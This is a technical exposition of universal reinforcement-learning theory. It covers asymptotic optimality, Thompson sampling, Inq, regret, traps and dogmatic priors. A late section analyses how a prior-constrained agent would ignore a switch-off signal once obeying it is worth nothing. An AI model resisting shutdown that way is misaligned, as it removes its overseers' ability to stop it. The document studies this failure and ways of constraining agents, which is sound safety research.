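The proof below is Leike's version of a theorem from Orseau's *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). An agent has two buttons. In environment E, each press of the left button gives a reward of 0.5. Pressing the right button starts a stretch in which the agent receives 0 whatever it does, and after that it can choose again. If the agent presses it at step t, the stretch is so long that at most 1/t of the remaining discount weight lies beyond it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the stretch lasts 459 steps for a press at step 100 and 917 steps for a press at step 10,000.

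Suppose that the agent presses right infinitely often in E. Just before such a press at step t, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t. By on-policy convergence, the agent's own estimate of that value approaches the truth, so at these moments the estimate must also fall towards 0. But E is deterministic, so its posterior weight never drops below its prior weight w(E), and always pressing left has value 0.5 in E. A Bayes-optimal policy π therefore satisfies

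V(π, ξ, h) ≥ w(E) × 0.5

after every history h. The estimate cannot both fall towards 0 and stay above a fixed positive number. Hence there is a step t₀ after which the agent never presses right again.

Now let environment E′ behave exactly like E before t₀, and from then on let the right button always give a reward of 1. The agent sees the same percepts in E′ as in E, so it makes the same choices and keeps pressing left. It receives 0.5 at every step when it could have 1. E′ is computable, because its program only has to contain the number t₀, so the agent's prior gave it some weight.

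Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent eventually settles for its current strategy when further exploration no longer seems worthwhile. A simplified case shows why no prior can prevent it. Suppose that in every environment the agent considers, the left button gives reward 0.5, and the right button leads either to reward 1 forever or to the dead stretch. From step 100 on, a failed attempt leaves at most 1% of the value, so the agent presses right only if it gives success a probability of at least 0.495 or so. Each failure then multiplies the weight of E by at least 1.98. Since a weight can't exceed 1, an agent that gave E a weight of one in a million can fail at most 20 times. With another prior, the limit would be different but still finite.

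Some priors, such as the dogmatic prior, keep an agent on a bad policy, possibly without a single experiment. Orseau's theorem shows that no Bayes-optimal agent, however sensible its prior, eventually does as well as possible in every computable environment. The environment in which the agent fails depends on its prior through t₀. This failure is milder than the dogmatic one, because an agent that gives up after 20 failed attempts that lost it reward isn't behaving foolishly, and it still collects half of the available reward.

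The economist Michael Rothschild described a related effect in 1974. He modeled a shop trying out prices as a bandit problem and showed that even if it experiments optimally, it can still settle on the wrong price forever. For example, suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives a reward of 1 with a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, both equally likely at first. With a discount factor of 0.9, a Bayes-optimal agent tries the uncertain arm but abandons it for good if the first pull gives 0. If the arm is the good one, the agent eventually abandons it with probability 1/9. This failure depends on unlucky draws, whereas in E′ the agent fails with certainty.

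### An exception for ergodic processes

A prior over a narrower class can avoid the effect. Hutter's exception applies to ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent returns to every state whatever policy it follows. The value of the Bayes-optimal policy converges to the best possible value if the prior covers only such processes with finitely many states and gives each a positive weight, and if the effective horizon grows without limit.

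Leike explains the reason with a policy that starts afresh at step t. It ignores everything that has happened, explores until it is nearly certain how the process works, and then acts optimally. Suppose this exploration takes 1,000 steps. If the discount weights fall as 1/t², those steps carry about 1,000/(t + 1,000) of the remaining weight, which is half at step 1,000 but only 1% at step 99,000. As t grows, starting afresh therefore becomes nearly optimal in every process of the class.

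Define the gap of a policy as the difference between the best possible value and the policy's own value, both measured from the current history. The Bayes-optimal policy does at least as well in the mixture as a fresh start, which gives

w(μ | h) × (Bayes-optimal policy's gap in μ) ≤ Σ w(ν | h) × (fresh start's gap in ν)

The right side goes to 0. The posterior weight of the true environment μ stays above some positive number with probability 1, so the gap in μ also goes to 0.

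The argument needs both conditions. With a constant discount factor of 0.99, the next 1,000 steps always carry more than 99.99% of the weight, so the reward lost by starting over never becomes negligible, and a dogmatic prior can keep the agent on a suboptimal policy. The prior must also include only ergodic processes. AIXI's prior includes others, so the argument gives AIXI no guarantee even in an ergodic environment.

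Hutter's general theorem also covers histories produced by some other policy. If that policy explores enough, a Bayes-optimal agent that takes over learns enough from the history to act well. This suggests letting an agent explore for some number of steps and then switching to the Bayes-optimal policy. Leike points out that this plan fails because the agent does not know the true environment, so it cannot tell when it has explored enough.

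### Three forms of asymptotic optimality

A policy is asymptotically optimal in a class if its gap D(t) at step t goes to 0 in every environment in the class. D(t) is random because the history is partly random, so it can go to 0 in several senses.

| Form | Requirement | Large mistakes that may continue forever |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | D(t) → 0 with probability 1 | None |
| In mean | The expected value of D(t) → 0 | Those whose probability at step t falls to 0 |
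| Weak | (D(1) + … + D(t))/t → 0 with probability 1 | Those that take up a vanishing share of the time |

Lattimore and Hutter introduced the strong and weak forms in 2011. The strong form implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. Suppose the gap is 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 at all other steps. The policy is weakly optimal because its mistakes become rare, but it is not optimal in mean because the expected gap keeps returning to 1.

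For the opposite case, divide time into blocks, where block n runs from step 2^n to step 2^(n+1) − 1. Let the gap be 1 throughout block n with probability 1/n, independently of the other blocks, and 0 otherwise. The expected gap goes to 0, so the policy is optimal in mean. But with probability 1, the gap is 1 in infinitely many blocks, and by the end of each such block it has been 1 on more than half of all steps so far. The average gap therefore does not converge to 0.

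In E′, a Bayes-optimal agent has a gap of 0.5 at every step after t₀, so it fails all three standards.

### Why the strong form requires chance

To be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, an agent has to explore infinitely often, and for a whole effective horizon each time, because a new reward may become available at any step and may appear only after a long series of actions. Lattimore and Hutter used this to prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the discount function is computable.

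Suppose the left button gives a reward of 0.5 and the right button gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next 29 steps carry about a quarter of the weight, so a policy that is about to press right 29 times in a row has a value at least 0.125 below the optimum. A strongly optimal policy can do this only finitely often, so after some step T it never does so again. Now suppose the environment changes from step T on, so that after 29 right presses in a row each further right press gives a reward of 1. The policy never reaches the new reward, so its value is at most 0.5, while pressing right from then on has a value of about 0.75.

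The proof needs a step T after which the policy is certain never to make 29 right presses in a row. A policy that chooses at random may have no such step. Suppose an agent presses right at step t with probability t^(−1/29), independently each time. This probability goes to 0, so the gap in the original environment does too. But the chance of a run of 29 right presses starting at step t is roughly 1/t, and these chances sum to infinity, so the agent keeps making such runs. It also approaches good behaviour very slowly, and at step 1,000,000 it still presses right 62% of the time.

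A table of optimality standards in Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper lists the strong form as "impossible", citing the 2011 theorem. That is correct only for deterministic policies, the only kind the paper considered. Leike's thesis states this restriction, and Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, listed the question for random policies as open. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, settled it by constructing an agent that attains the strong form. The 2015 table also described the weak form as the only possible nontrivial standard, which is no longer true either.

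### Agents that attain each form

An agent can learn in a Markov decision process by occasionally taking a random action, but this does not suffice in general. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* notes that such simple exploration strategies are asymptotically optimal only in much more restricted classes of environments.

**BayesExp**, which Tor Lattimore defined in his 2013 thesis, is weakly asymptotically optimal. He and Hutter had earlier found a weakly asymptotically optimal agent for deterministic environments that explores in bursts of random actions. BayesExp normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy. When the information it expects to gain about which environment it is in exceeds a threshold, it explores for a whole effective horizon to gather that information. The threshold falls over time.

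BayesExp explores less and less because there is only a limited amount to learn. The entropy of a prior is roughly the average number of bits needed to identify the environment, and the agent cannot expect to gain more than that. Suppose the entropy is 20 bits and the threshold is 0.01 bits. The agent can then expect at most about 2,000 phases of exploration. At 459 steps each, these take at most about 918,000 steps, which is less than 1% of the agent's steps once it has taken 92 million. As the threshold falls, more phases become possible, so the proof requires the horizon divided by the threshold to grow more slowly than t.

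This condition rules out discount functions under which the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. If an agent must explore from step t to step 2t, exploration worsens its performance on half of the steps in its average, however large t is. Lattimore and Hutter proved that under one such discount function, no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal.

**Thompson sampling** attains optimality in mean. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for what is now called a bandit problem. The agent samples an environment from its posterior, follows that environment's optimal policy for one effective horizon, and then samples again. Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between its value and the optimal value goes to 0 in every countable class of environments, with no condition on how fast the horizon grows.

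In the opening two-button example, the prior puts weight 0.6 on hell being behind the right button and 0.4 on heaven. A Thompson sampler therefore draws the heaven world with probability 0.4 and presses right. If it draws the hell world instead, it presses left and has the same chance of pressing right after the next draw. The probability that it has still not pressed right after ten draws is 0.6%. Once it presses right, it finds heaven if heaven is there and ruins itself otherwise.

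In general, an environment that predicts too much reward loses weight when the agent acts on it and gets less than expected. One that predicts too little may keep its weight while the agent acts on it, as the hell world does here. But the agent also draws other environments, and acting on those provides the missing evidence. Leike gives this as the intuition, although the proof for stochastic environments uses a different method because low rewards there may be bad luck.

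Thompson sampling does not attain the strong form, because the agent commits to a plan for a whole horizon. In the counterexample, the agent must press the same button twice to check for a hidden reward that does not exist. After the first press it could still turn back and lose only one step, but it follows its plan and loses two. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value at that moment is at least 0.045 below the optimal value, and such moments recur forever. Leike and colleagues expect that drawing a new environment at every step could give the strong form under strong assumptions about discounting. They leave open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe it as weakly optimal, but the 2016 theorem they cite proves only convergence in mean.

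Thompson sampling also explores differently from BayesExp. Suppose a control panel displays a complicated pattern that has no effect on any reward. BayesExp may study the pattern because it is informative. A Thompson sampler has no reason to, since studying the pattern is not part of an optimal policy in any environment it might draw.

**Inq**, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, attains the strong form if its horizon is bounded, as it is under geometric discounting. Like BayesExp, it seeks information, but it never commits itself to an expedition. At every step it decides afresh, at random, whether to take the Bayes-optimal action or the next action of some expedition. For an expedition of m steps, the probability of taking its next action is

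the smaller of 1/(m²(m + 1)) and η × (expected information gain)

where η is a constant. An expedition that began a few steps ago remains available, so the agent always has some chance of completing it. The cap of 1/(m²(m + 1)) ensures that the probabilities add up to at most 1.

As long as Inq has not tried an informative experiment, the expected information gain from it does not disappear, so the probability of trying it stays above 0 and Inq eventually tries it. The total amount of information is finite, so the overall probability of exploring still goes to 0. Inq eventually predicts accurately what would follow from every course of action over its horizon, including those it rarely takes, and then nearly always takes the best one.

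The proof relies on the prior having finite entropy, so Cohen and colleagues replace the usual weights 2^(−K(ν)) with 2^(−(1+ε)K(ν)) for any ε > 0, rescaled to add up to 1. The new weights shrink slightly faster as K(ν) grows. The theorem holds for any choice of the universal machine that defines K.

The agent can take a very long time to reach the optimality that the strong guarantee describes. At each step, it chooses a ten-step expedition with probability at most 1/1,100, so the probability of completing one by choosing it ten times in a row is at most one in 2.6 × 10^30. The agent may take the same actions for other reasons, such as a shorter expedition, but the theorem does not guarantee that this happens soon.

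Agents that planned only six steps ahead were compared in simulated mazes with a single dispenser. A simplified Inq performed about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling on a 10-by-10 grid, and both Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling on a 20-by-20 grid. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the Thompson sampler often sampled a maze whose dispenser was too far away to reach in six steps, and then moved at random. The test compares exploration methods in a small class of environments and cannot confirm a theorem about the limit.

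In 2019, Cohen and colleagues left open whether an agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class. They suspected that none can, because the distance it has to look ahead would grow faster than it can learn. Catt's *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022) still lists the same form of optimality for each of the three agents: weak for BayesExp, in mean for Thompson sampling and strong for Inq.

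None of these agents is computable for the class of all computable environments. For any computable deterministic policy, there is a computable environment that predicts the policy's next action and gives a reward of 1 only if the policy takes a different action. The policy then receives no reward, although a reward of 1 is available at every step. If the policy chooses randomly between two buttons, the environment can reward only the less likely button, which limits the policy to about half the available reward. Inq can be computable for smaller classes, such as finite ones. For the full class, Leike constructed a weakly optimal agent that is limit computable, which means that a program can keep revising its answer for each action until it settles on the right one, but nobody can tell when it has settled.

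### How the prior still affects behaviour

Asymptotic optimality guarantees that an agent will eventually overcome a bad prior, but the prior still affects how long this takes. In the bandit with a safe arm and an untried arm that is equally likely to give a reward of 0.9 or 0.1, a dogmatic prior with a threshold of 0.01 keeps a Bayes-optimal agent on the safe arm forever. A Thompson sampler tries the other arm only when it draws an environment with the higher reward and no threat of hell, which has a probability of about 0.005. This takes 202 draws on average, or about 93,000 steps if each draw lasts 459 steps. With a threshold of 2 × 10^(−7), the average wait is 4.6 billion steps.

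A designer can also make a Thompson sampler behave almost exactly like AIXI. Since a universal mixture ξ is a semicomputable environment, the prior can give it a weight of 0.999. If the remaining 0.001 is spread over all environments in the same proportions as in ξ, both parts of the prior make the same predictions, so no experience can change the weight of ξ. The agent then follows the Bayes-optimal policy for ξ in an average of 999 draws out of 1,000. Leike and colleagues conclude that such a sampler can have nearly the highest possible Legg-Hutter intelligence, as measured by ξ.

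This agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, even though a Bayes-optimal agent is not. It follows the Bayes-optimal policy nearly all the time, but in E′ one of the rare other draws will eventually lead it to press the right button and find the reward of 1. The Bayes-optimal policy alone would never have found this reward. After the agent finds it, the Bayes-optimal policy also presses right, because it is based on the same history.

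With a less favourable prior, Thompson sampling can lose much more reward than Bayes-optimal behaviour. Leike gives the example of a bandit with n + 1 arms. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1 − ε, one of the other n arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. If the n possibilities are equally likely and ε is small enough, it is Bayes-optimal to pull arm 1 forever, which loses ε per step compared with the best arm. A Thompson sampler always draws a bandit in which some other arm is best, so it tries those arms one after another and loses a reward of 1 each time it picks the wrong one.

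Over n steps, the Bayes-optimal agent loses εn and the Thompson sampler loses about n/2. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the losses are 1 and about 500. Once the sampler has found the best arm, it gains only 0.001 per step on the Bayes-optimal agent, so it needs about half a million steps to catch up. This assumes that the sampler draws again after every pull. If it kept each draw for 459 steps, it would test only three arms in 1,000 steps and would very probably lose the full 1,000.

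### No guarantee for any finite time

All three forms of asymptotic optimality concern only the limit, so they don't constrain what an agent does in any finite stretch of time. Leike says an agent may be "arbitrarily lazy" without violating the standard. For example, an agent can do nothing, or follow any other policy, for a trillion steps, then begin Thompson sampling and still be asymptotically optimal in mean.

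A guarantee about the limit fits poorly with discounting. However patient an agent is, nearly all of the initial discount weight lies within some finite time, and the guarantee does not cover what the agent does in that time.

Small classes of environments have bounds on how long learning takes, but the class of all computable environments is too varied to have a single bound. Suppose an environment gives reward 0 until the agent enters a secret code of 40 presses on two buttons, and reward 1 forever afterwards. There are about 1.1 trillion such codes, and a failed attempt reveals only that the code was wrong. Within 500 billion steps, an agent can test fewer than half of the codes. For every agent, even one that chooses at random, there is therefore a code that it has less than an even chance of finding in that time.

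Until the agent finds the code, its gap is about 0.67 with a discount factor of 0.99, because someone who knew the code could enter it at once. Each extra press doubles the number of possible codes, and the class contains codes of every length. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually finds the code in every environment in the class, but no fixed number of steps is enough for all of them.

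## What exploration costs when mistakes cannot be undone

An agent can try every 40-press code in about 44 trillion steps. It loses a lot of reward while searching but none after it finds the right code, so its average loss per step eventually falls towards 0. This works because a wrong code only wastes time. If a wrong code led to hell, the agent would get only one attempt, no matter how patient it was.

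### Regret

Regret compares an agent with the best it could have done from the start. Over m steps, the regret of a policy π in an environment μ is

R(m) = highest expected total reward of any policy in μ − expected total reward of π in μ

Leike does not discount rewards here, so a reward at step 10,000 matters as much as one at step 1. Regret over m steps, R(m), is linear if it grows in proportion to m, and sublinear if R(m)/m goes to 0. A class of environments is learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret in it. Bandits are learnable, since the worst-case regret of the best algorithms grows like √(km) with k arms. Ignoring a constant factor, worst-case regret with ten arms averages about 0.03 per step over 10,000 steps and 0.003 over a million.

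The class of all computable environments is not learnable, and two of its members are enough to prove it. In environment μ₁, taking action α first leads permanently to hell, and taking β first leads permanently to heaven. In μ₂, the outcomes are swapped. Hutter already used this pair when he introduced AIXI in 2000.

| First action | Regret in μ₁ | Regret in μ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| α | m | 0 |
| β | 0 | m |
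| Toss a fair coin | m/2 | m/2 |

A deterministic policy has to begin with α or β, so it has linear regret in one of the two environments. Choosing at random only divides the regret between them. If the agent takes α with probability p, its regret is pm in one environment and (1 − p)m in the other, which adds up to m.

Yet all three policies are asymptotically optimal in this class. Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, and after the first step every policy does equally well from there. Regret also includes what the agent lost by getting into that position.

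### Environments that allow recovery

Leike showed that the two standards agree when the agent can recover from its mistakes. Let V*(h) be the best possible value in μ after a history h. He calls μ recoverable if, as t grows, the expected V*(h) after t − 1 steps of any policy, however bad, approaches the expected V*(h) after t − 1 steps of the best one. After enough steps, even an agent that has done everything wrong can switch to the best policy and expect to do almost as well from then on as if it had followed that policy from the start.

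Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discount function. Suppose that an agent normally receives a reward of 1 per step, but a mistake sends it down a corridor where it receives 0 for 100 steps before it can return. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent loses 63% of the remaining value whenever it enters the corridor, so the environment is not recoverable. If the discount weights instead fall as e^(−√t)/√t, the agent's horizon grows as it ages. It then loses 39% by entering the corridor at step 10,000, 5% at step 1,000,000 and 0.5% at step 100 million. The environment is recoverable because this loss shrinks toward zero.

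Recoverability holds in every partially observable Markov decision process with finitely many states where the agent can always get from any state to any other, provided the horizon grows without limit. Being able to reach every state is a weaker condition than the ergodicity assumed in Hutter's theorem, under which the agent returns to every state whatever it does.

Leike's theorem is that if μ is recoverable, a policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean in μ has sublinear regret there. It also requires that the discount function give every step a positive weight, that the weights never increase, and that the effective horizon grow more slowly than t.

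| Discount function | Weight of step t | Effective horizon | Meets the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | Equal up to a last step, then 0 | Shrinks | No |
| Geometric | γ^t | Constant | Yes, but few environments are recoverable |
| Power | t^(−β), with β > 1 | Grows in proportion to t | No |
| Subgeometric | e^(−√t)/√t | Grows roughly like √t | Yes |

An agent has no reason to avoid losses at steps that carry no weight, and if the weights rise and fall, it may take its losses when the weights are low. Under power discounting, the agent may keep devoting a fixed share of its whole life to exploration.

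The proof combines the two assumptions. Asymptotic optimality brings the agent's value close to the best value available from its position, and recoverability brings that close to what the best policy would have had. A lemma then turns this statement about discounted values into one about plain sums. If the discounted average of the agent's shortfall stays below ε from step t₀ on, then

R(m) ≤ t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + H(m) × (1 + ε)/(1 − ε)

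where H(m) is the effective horizon at step m. For example, take subgeometric discounting with ε = 0.01 and t₀ = 10,000. The bound is about 29,300 after a million steps, or 2.9% of the steps, and 1.1% after 100 million. A smaller ε brings the limit closer to 0 but requires a later t₀. Nobody knows t₀ in advance, so the theorem gives no rate.

Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class, provided the discount function meets the required conditions. Leike and colleagues call the recoverability assumption unavoidable for such a bound. Without it, even an agent that knows μ can have linear regret, because the agent maximizes discounted rewards while regret is calculated from undiscounted ones. For example, one action might give a reward of 1 for ten steps and then lead to hell, where the reward is always 0, while another gives a reward of 0.5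 forever. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first action has a value of 0.999 and the second 0.5. The agent takes the first, and after 1,000 steps its regret is 490.

The converse of the theorem is false. If one arm of a bandit always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, an agent that pulls the bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a regret of 20 after a million steps. But at each of those steps its value is at least 1 − γ below the optimal value, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal in mean.

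### How a trapped agent meets the standard

Asymptotic optimality is a doubtful goal in environments with traps. Once an agent is stuck in hell, all its actions are equally good, so any of them is optimal. Leike and Hutter noted in 2015 that an agent can therefore achieve weak asymptotic optimality by steering into a trap. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues make the same criticism of every standard that judges an agent only from the position its own errors have left it in.

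Asymptotic optimality also drives agents into traps. In the heaven world of the opening example, an agent falls short by 0.5 for as long as it presses left, so an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually press right, with probability 1. The hell world looks identical until the agent presses right, so it does so there with probability 1 too, and then loses 0.5 per step forever.

This happens no matter how unlikely heaven is. If heaven has a weight of 0.001, pressing right is worth 0.001 on average and pressing left is worth 0.5, but the agent still has to press right at some point. Leike states the general dilemma in a form suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord: an agent in such a class either gets caught in a trap or fails to be asymptotically optimal.

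### Exploring until ruin

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a much more general version in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that later percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions. The theorem covers any event definable from the agent's whole history.

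An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps getting recognisable chances to cause it. This requires a type of situation that recurs forever and that a program can recognise. It also requires a computable policy that, when followed for some fixed number of steps from that situation, causes the event with at least some fixed probability above 0. An agent is incapacitated if its own destruction is not accessible infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues have in mind agents such as a person or an autopilot, which would have to lose a great deal of ability before they could no longer destroy themselves. The word does not suit a chess program, because it never had that ability.

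The one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that the agent's value does not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1. Individual rewards of 1 may recur forever, as long as they do not fill nearly the whole effective horizon. Without this assumption, an agent could receive almost perfect rewards forever and stop exploring, because it would have almost nothing to gain.

Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. The same holds for a weakly optimal agent if "incapacitated" is defined more loosely, to allow further chances of destruction as long as the share of the agent's time they take up tends to zero.

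To see why, suppose a robot gets a reward of 0.5 per step and passes a furnace every day. Each time it enters the furnace, it has a 10% chance of being destroyed. It enters seven times, survives, and then stays out for good. Some computable environment is identical to the real one until the eighth entry, then gives a reward of 1 per step forever. After the same seven entries, the robot would stay out there too and miss half of the available reward each time it passed the furnace, so it is not strongly asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies if it stops after any other number of entries. A strongly asymptotically optimal robot therefore keeps entering for as long as it can, and its chance of surviving 44 entries is below 1%.

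If the dangerous act takes several steps, the proof uses induction on the number of steps. An agent that keeps completing all but the last step is one action away from a possible heaven each time, so it must keep taking the last step too.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a childhood memory. One of them used to wonder whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous.

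The theorem doesn't specify when the robot will be ruined, because asymptotic optimality doesn't require it to explore by any particular time. The result also depends on how broad the class of worlds is, because the robot has to enter the furnace again only if it must do well in a world where the eighth entry leads to heaven. A designer could exclude such worlds, but would then have to judge which worlds are plausible, and a prior is a way of making such judgements.

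### When it is right to stop exploring

This is an argument for going back to Bayes optimality. AIXI may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk, and Cohen and colleagues call this reasonable given their theorem. In the two-button example, a Bayes-optimal agent presses right only if its prior gives heaven a weight above 0.5.

Giving up exploration can be reasonable even without a trap, as with Orseau's good enough effect. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second either gives 0 forever or gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9 and their prior, trying the second action at the start has a value of at least 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will always give 0 rises to 102/103, and another try has a value of at most 0.455.

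Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, reaches a similar position by studying regret. A policy's Bayesian regret is the gap between the best possible value and the policy's value, averaged over environments weighted by the prior. Kosoy calls a prior learnable if policies can be chosen, one for each discount factor, so that their Bayesian regret goes to 0 as the discount factor approaches 1. An early irreversible mistake still counts in full because she makes the agent more patient instead of evaluating only its later behavior.

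When an agent has to find out which of two buttons pays 1 and can switch after a wrong guess, its Bayesian regret is 0.05 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.005 with 0.99. The regret shrinks toward 0 as the discount factor approaches 1, so this prior is learnable. In the opening example, an informed agent gets 0.7 on average and the Bayes-optimal agent gets 0.2 less. This gap is the same at every discount factor, so the prior in that example is not learnable.

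Kosoy argues that priors with traps are unlearnable in general, and that the only obvious natural requirement for an agent is then to approximate Bayes optimality. She allows exceptions where the agent can learn about a trap without entering it. Suppose a label tells the agent where the right button leads, and reading it means forgoing one step's reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, reading first gives 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.693, so the regret is only 0.007. An option to do nothing can also help. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies bandits in which one action can do unlimited damage but the agent may abstain. Its cautious algorithm has sublinear regret whenever the inputs come from a fixed distribution.

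### What Bayes optimality leaves undecided

The dogmatic prior shows that nearly every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior, even one that leads the agent straight into a trap. Requiring Bayes optimality therefore rules out almost no policies until someone specifies the prior. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, likewise notes that the prior determines the optimal learning algorithm if the agent can do exact inference.

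Kosoy shares this worry, and gives the example of an agent that never lifts its left arm for fear of hell. She suspects that some optimism is part of being rational, and points out that early experimenters with electricity and chemistry could not have ruled out disaster either. However, an agent with the same optimism would also walk into the furnace.

One alternative is to plan for the worst case over several priors. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy helped to develop, lets an agent leave some probabilities unspecified and choose the action with the best worst-case expected value. With the two buttons, such an agent presses left if it leaves the probability of hell unspecified. This is a good choice if hell is likely, but if heaven has a probability of 0.99, the agent gives up an average of 0.49 reward per step. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For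 Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) measured this loss in bandits with potentially catastrophic arms. In a relatively safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent had substantially higher regret than ordinary Bayesian agents.

Bayes optimality is also hard to compute, even for a short list of small Markov decision processes. Without traps, Thompson sampling runs in polynomial time on such a list and gets close to the Bayes-optimal value as the discount factor approaches 1. With traps, it no longer gets close to that value, because it can sample a hypothesis that recommends a fatal action. If such a hypothesis keeps a posterior weight of 0.001, the agent has a 63% chance of acting on it within 1,000 draws. Kosoy notes that finding the Bayes-optimal policy with traps is NP-hard in the number of states and hypotheses, even for deterministic environments, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP.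 There are also limits on how well an efficient algorithm can approximate the optimum.

She has proposed a more tractable rule: be optimistic where the agent would lose little by resolving its uncertainty, and pessimistic where it would lose a lot. In one version, every hypothesis has a list of safe actions. The agent explores only with actions that are safe under all the hypotheses it still considers possible, and as it rules hypotheses out, more actions become available. If the two buttons have a label, this agent reads it and then chooses correctly. Otherwise, it presses left forever, even in the world where the right button leads to heaven. In Hutter's pair of environments, where α and β are the only actions, it has no safe first move.

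## Choosing a prior in order to shape behaviour

Kosoy's cautious agent needs somebody to write its lists of safe actions. A designer could put the same judgements into the prior instead. Leike and Hutter's first theorem shows that a prior can keep an agent following almost any computable policy, so a designer can use the prior to control behaviour, much as they use the reward function.

### Trading weight against reward

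As with Legg-Hutter scores, only the product of an environment's weight and the values in it affects how a Bayesian agent ranks policies. In the opening example, pressing left is worth 0.5 more than pressing right in the hell world and 0.5 less in the heaven world. Multiplying these differences by the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.3 and 0.2, so the agent presses left. Another agent might consider the two worlds equally likely but care 1.5 times as much about what happens in the hell world as in the heaven world. Its products have the same ratio, so it also presses left, and nobody could tell the two agents apart by watching them choose.

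In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai (2009), a writer on decision theory, takes this exchange as a clue to what prior weights mean. He considers several interpretations and leans towards the one on which a weight expresses how much one cares about a world. He argues that a prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, yet every prior contains some information. A universal prior, for example, depends on which universal machine is chosen. Dai finds such arbitrariness easier to accept in values than in beliefs. A reader objects that one could then equally care only about worlds where everything turns out well. Dai replies that people don't actually have such preferences, and asks whether somebody convinced that all possible worlds are real would really spend all their money on lottery tickets.

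The exchange between weight and value is exact only if the agent doesn't see the rescaled values while it is acting, but an agent like AIXI observes its rewards and learns from them. Suppose a designer gives the two worlds equal weight and tries to restore the old behaviour by cutting all rewards in the heaven world by a third. The left button now gives a reward of 0.5 in the hell world and 0.33 in the heaven world. After one press the agent knows which world it is in, and in the heaven world it moves to the right button at the second step.

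A designer who uses rewards to keep an agent on a policy needs equipment that detects departures and withholds the reward. A dogmatic prior doesn't require this equipment, because the agent never tests the threat. However, the prior loses its effect if the agent departs once and still earns a reward, whereas a real penalty remains just as effective after repeated departures.

### The dogmatic prior as a design

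Suppose a designer wants an agent to follow π and gives AIXI the matching dogmatic prior. The construction requires a program for π, which the designer could run directly, whereas AIXI is incomputable. The agent learns about its environment while it follows π, but what it learns doesn't change its actions as long as V(π, ξ, h) stays above ε. In the bandit with the safe arm, it gets a reward of 0.3 per step, the same as a machine that can only pull that arm.

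The agent can behave differently from a program that runs π only when the expected value has fallen to the threshold or below. A designer might welcome this as a safeguard, since the agent can then abandon a policy that has stopped earning reward, but the designer does not control what the agent does next.

The agent can also stop following π at the worst moment. Suppose π works normally until a signal arrives and then switches the machine off, and a machine that is off receives no reward. Once the signal arrives, following π is worth 0. With ε = 0.01, ignoring the signal leads to hell with a probability of about 0.99. If ξ expects a value of 0.5 from carrying on, the remaining probability of about 0.0099 makes ignoring the signal worth about 0.005, so the agent ignores it. A smaller positive ε does not help, because ignoring the signal is still worth more than 0. The designer could solve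 the problem by giving a reward above the threshold while the machine is off, but that requires changing the reward function as well as the prior.

The approach is also vulnerable to mechanical faults. If a button misfires once in 10,000 presses, the first accidental departure from the policy comes after 10,000 steps on average. If the history records the press the machine actually made, and a reward follows, the prior no longer has any effect.

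### Hell outside a permitted set

A less wasteful design would rule out some actions and let the agent choose freely among the others. Leike and Hutter don't consider this design, so what follows is an inference from their proof.

Suppose a program specifies, for every history h, a non-empty set A(h) of permitted actions. The environment ν behaves like ξ until the agent takes a forbidden action, and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The designer mixes ν with ξ in the same proportions as in the dogmatic prior, and the weight of ν again stays at 1/(1 + ε) as long as the agent takes only permitted actions.

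Write V(A, ξ, h) for the highest value in ξ of any policy that takes only permitted actions from h onwards. Such a policy has the same value in ξ′. Any plan that begins with a forbidden action is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). Hence, if

V(A, ξ, h) > ε

the agent's next action is a permitted one. If A(h) never contains anything except the action of π, this is the original theorem.

Inside the set, the agent explores and learns as ξ recommends. Its plan may still include a forbidden action in some future where the permitted ones have become almost worthless. Together, such actions add at most ε/(1 + ε) to the plan's value, so replacing them all with permitted actions would leave the plan within ε of the best permitted policy.

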